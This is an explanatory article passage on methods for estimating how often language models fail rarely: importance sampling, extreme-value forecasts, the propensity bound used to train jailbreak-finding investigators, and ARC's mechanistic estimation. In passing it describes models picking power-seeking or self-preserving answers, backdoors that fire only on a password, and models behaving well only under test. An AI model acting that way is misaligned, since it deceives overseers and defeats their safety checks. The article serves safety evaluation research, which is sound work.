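This weakness already affects small models. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the tests without this adjustment, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. In those cases it had found no failing input, so its estimate was no more informative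 than the result of any other failed search. The recombining method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with many sets of last-layer numbers, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the sets pass each of eight thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The sets come from a curve fitted to real ones, so the estimate is wrong if the curve is wrong in its tails. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, this method did best on the models with one and four layers and tied with recombining on the other. When underestimates were penalised much more, recombining did best because it tends to overestimate, which a developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably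 prefer.

All of these tests concern a single token. For whole replies, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that blends the model with a second one and extrapolates back to the original. It needed a thirtieth of the usual number of replies to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B behaves harmfully. However, the estimate can be too low if the two models misbehave in different ways. Suppose the second model insults people by calling them "numbskull", while the original would nearly always say "buffoon". Blending makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation can recover the original's tiny probability of saying "numbskull" and miss most of its insults.

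### Forecasting from near misses

A simple count of failures also ignores that, even in a million clean tests, some inputs may have come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to a given query shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is giving one exact reply, they can compute this chance from the model's token probabilities in one run, so they can measure a chance of one in a billion without seeing the model give that reply.

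With enough queries, even small probabilities add up. If query i has an elicitation probability of pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For a million queries with a chance of one in a million each, this is 63%. In practice, much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests a pattern for how they grow. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n,

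log(−log Q(n)) = A − B log n,

where A and B are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the line gives a probability of one in nine million (e⁻¹⁶) for the worst query in 100, and one in 3,000 (e⁻⁸) for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the forecast is 2% (e⁻⁴) for the worst in 10,000 and 14% (e⁻²) for the worst in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries and one reply to each would probably have found nothing.

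In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and Jones and colleagues computed how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful reply to each query. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

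They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under any of 100,000 system prompts. When no prompt in the test sample made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average.

The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, and the simulations didn't cover changes in the kind of query. The method also needs near misses. If a model misbehaves only when a message contains a certain password, messages without it may have no unusual elicitation probability. The ten highest scores are then unrelated to the password, and extending the line won't reveal it.

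### A limit from below

Transluce is a non-profit research lab that trains investigator models. In a profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it describes its propensity bound, or PRBO, as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a written description. Such a bound follows from importance sampling applied to replies. Let p be the original model, q a second source of replies that shows the behaviour more readily, and S(x, y) a judge's positive score for reply y to prompt x. The average score under p equals the average of S × p/q under q. Since the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms,

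log E over y from p of [S(x, y)] ≥ E over y from q of [log S(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

The last two terms correct for q's greater tendency to show the behaviour. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its replies to some prompt, and S is 1 for all of those. If q produces only those replies, in the same proportions as p, each is 1,000 times as probable under q as under p, and the bound is exactly 0.1%. If q instead produces odd replies about goblins that are a million times as probable under q as under p, the bound is one in a million, which is still valid but far below the true rate.

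*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the bound as a reward to train an investigator. The bound rises as the original model gets closer to giving the high-scoring replies, so the investigator can improve before it has elicited any real examples. A high value proves that the model has a problem on the prompts tested, but a low value is not reassuring, because it can mean either that the model rarely shows the behaviour or that q imitated it badly.

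### Estimating without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe that doesn't depend on having seen a failure or something close to one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives one ARC researcher's own account of the programme. ARC hopes to watch a model being trained, record the structure it acquires, and use that record to make the estimate. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

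The estimates have to be mechanistic, though ARC admits it has no clear definition of the word. The main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This also applies to a model's parts, so it rules out assuming that two neurons correlated in 100 samples are correlated in general.

ARC's example is to estimate how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and let S be the average of λ over all these numbers. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that λ is +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. These values add up to 40, so sampling estimates S as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing λ for one number doesn't help predict it for the others. It therefore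 still estimates every unchecked term as 0, and its estimate of S is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

If the presumption is right, the mechanistic estimate is much better than sampling, which has a typical error of 0.03 from chance alone. Mathematicians have proved that the two values are about equally common, but they have not proved the independence part. If the presumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate can be very wrong too. For a function that always equals +1, sampling would give the correct average at once, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone supplied the reason for the pattern. ARC believes that such a reason always exists and can be given to the estimator as advice.

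Mechanistic estimation is attractive for a model that might behave well only during tests, because its estimates never rely on good behaviour on samples carrying over to other inputs. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has proved versions of it for particular cases.

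### What works for random networks

The best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of layered network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

For a single unit, this takes no samples. If z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Ten thousand random samples would give the same answer with a typical error of 0.006. For a whole network, the method works through the layers:

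1. Start with the means and covariances of the inputs.
2. Use the weights to compute the same quantities for the sums that enter the next layer.
3. Work out how ReLU changes them.
4. Repeat until the output.

The distributions inside the network aren't exactly normal, so the method also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how the distributions differ from normal ones. Tracking more of them improves accuracy in wide networks but takes more computation.

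For a network of fixed depth that is n units wide, sampling needs computation proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs computation proportional to only n/ε² when ε is at most about 1/n. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. On networks with eight, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

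The method was especially good at rare events. One test estimated the probability that an internal value would rise above 3. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,700. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% at about one in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives when the event was nearly 100 times rarer than that.

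### From random networks to trained ones

There is very little evidence for trained networks. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on their estimate to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. They note that Fischer and colleagues trained small models on handwritten digits in 2022 with a version that tracks only means and covariances. Neither experiment comes close to estimating how often a language model would do something catastrophic.

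The estimator treats the weights as unstructured, but training gives them structure. Wu and colleagues suggest treating weights as partly structured and partly random, but leave the details to future work. Someone would also have to find the structure, and cryptography suggests that this could be infeasible from the finished weights alone. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. For example, if a model learned a chemical fact that no human knew and could use it to cause harm, the estimator would receive the same fact as advice and could account for that use.

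How to do this is mostly conjecture. ARC has no general way to write the advice down and, according to the 2026 account, doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. Its author says that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag. He also suggests a possible starting point. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned without any training data, so in principle a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describes it completely. But running that program means repeating the whole of training, so useful advice might consist of a series of longer programs that run faster.

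An estimator would also need a description of real inputs. Analysing a model's weights can't show how many users want help with homework, so ARC would learn this from samples. Training may have shaped the model to fool people, but ARC considers the samples safe to learn from because nothing has shaped users' requests that way, unless someone has deliberately tampered with the data. Finally, the method needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the account describes as the most neglected part of the programme. Writing that definition is the same problem as writing the checker, and a better estimator doesn't remove it.

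### What each number means

The approaches differ in what developers have to supply and in what they get back.

| Approach | What it needs | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Independent inputs like those in use | An upper limit on the failure rate, at a chosen confidence |
| Failed optimised search | Access to the model and a record of finding known flaws | A lower probability that a flaw exists, but no failure rate |
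| Importance sampling | Known input probabilities and a search that reaches failures | An estimate of the rate, often zero if the search fails |
| Activation extrapolation | Samples and the model's internal activity | An estimate that relies on a guess about rare activity |
| Extreme-value forecast | Queries like those in use, with the probability of failure on each | A forecast of the risk from many more queries |
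| Propensity bound | Replies that show the behaviour, with their probabilities under two sources | A lower limit on the behaviour for given prompts |
| Mechanistic estimate | Weights, a description of the inputs and probably the training history | A best guess from the structure known so far |

A developer could use all of these today except the mechanistic estimate of a trained network, and some of them work well together. Suppose a million random prompts produce no failures, and the propensity bound gives a minimum failure rate of one in ten million for the same kind of prompt. The true rate is then probably between one in ten million and three in a million, so a billion uses would lead to between 100 and 3,000 failures. More samples without failures could lower the upper figure, but the developer would have to change the model to bring the true rate below the lower one.
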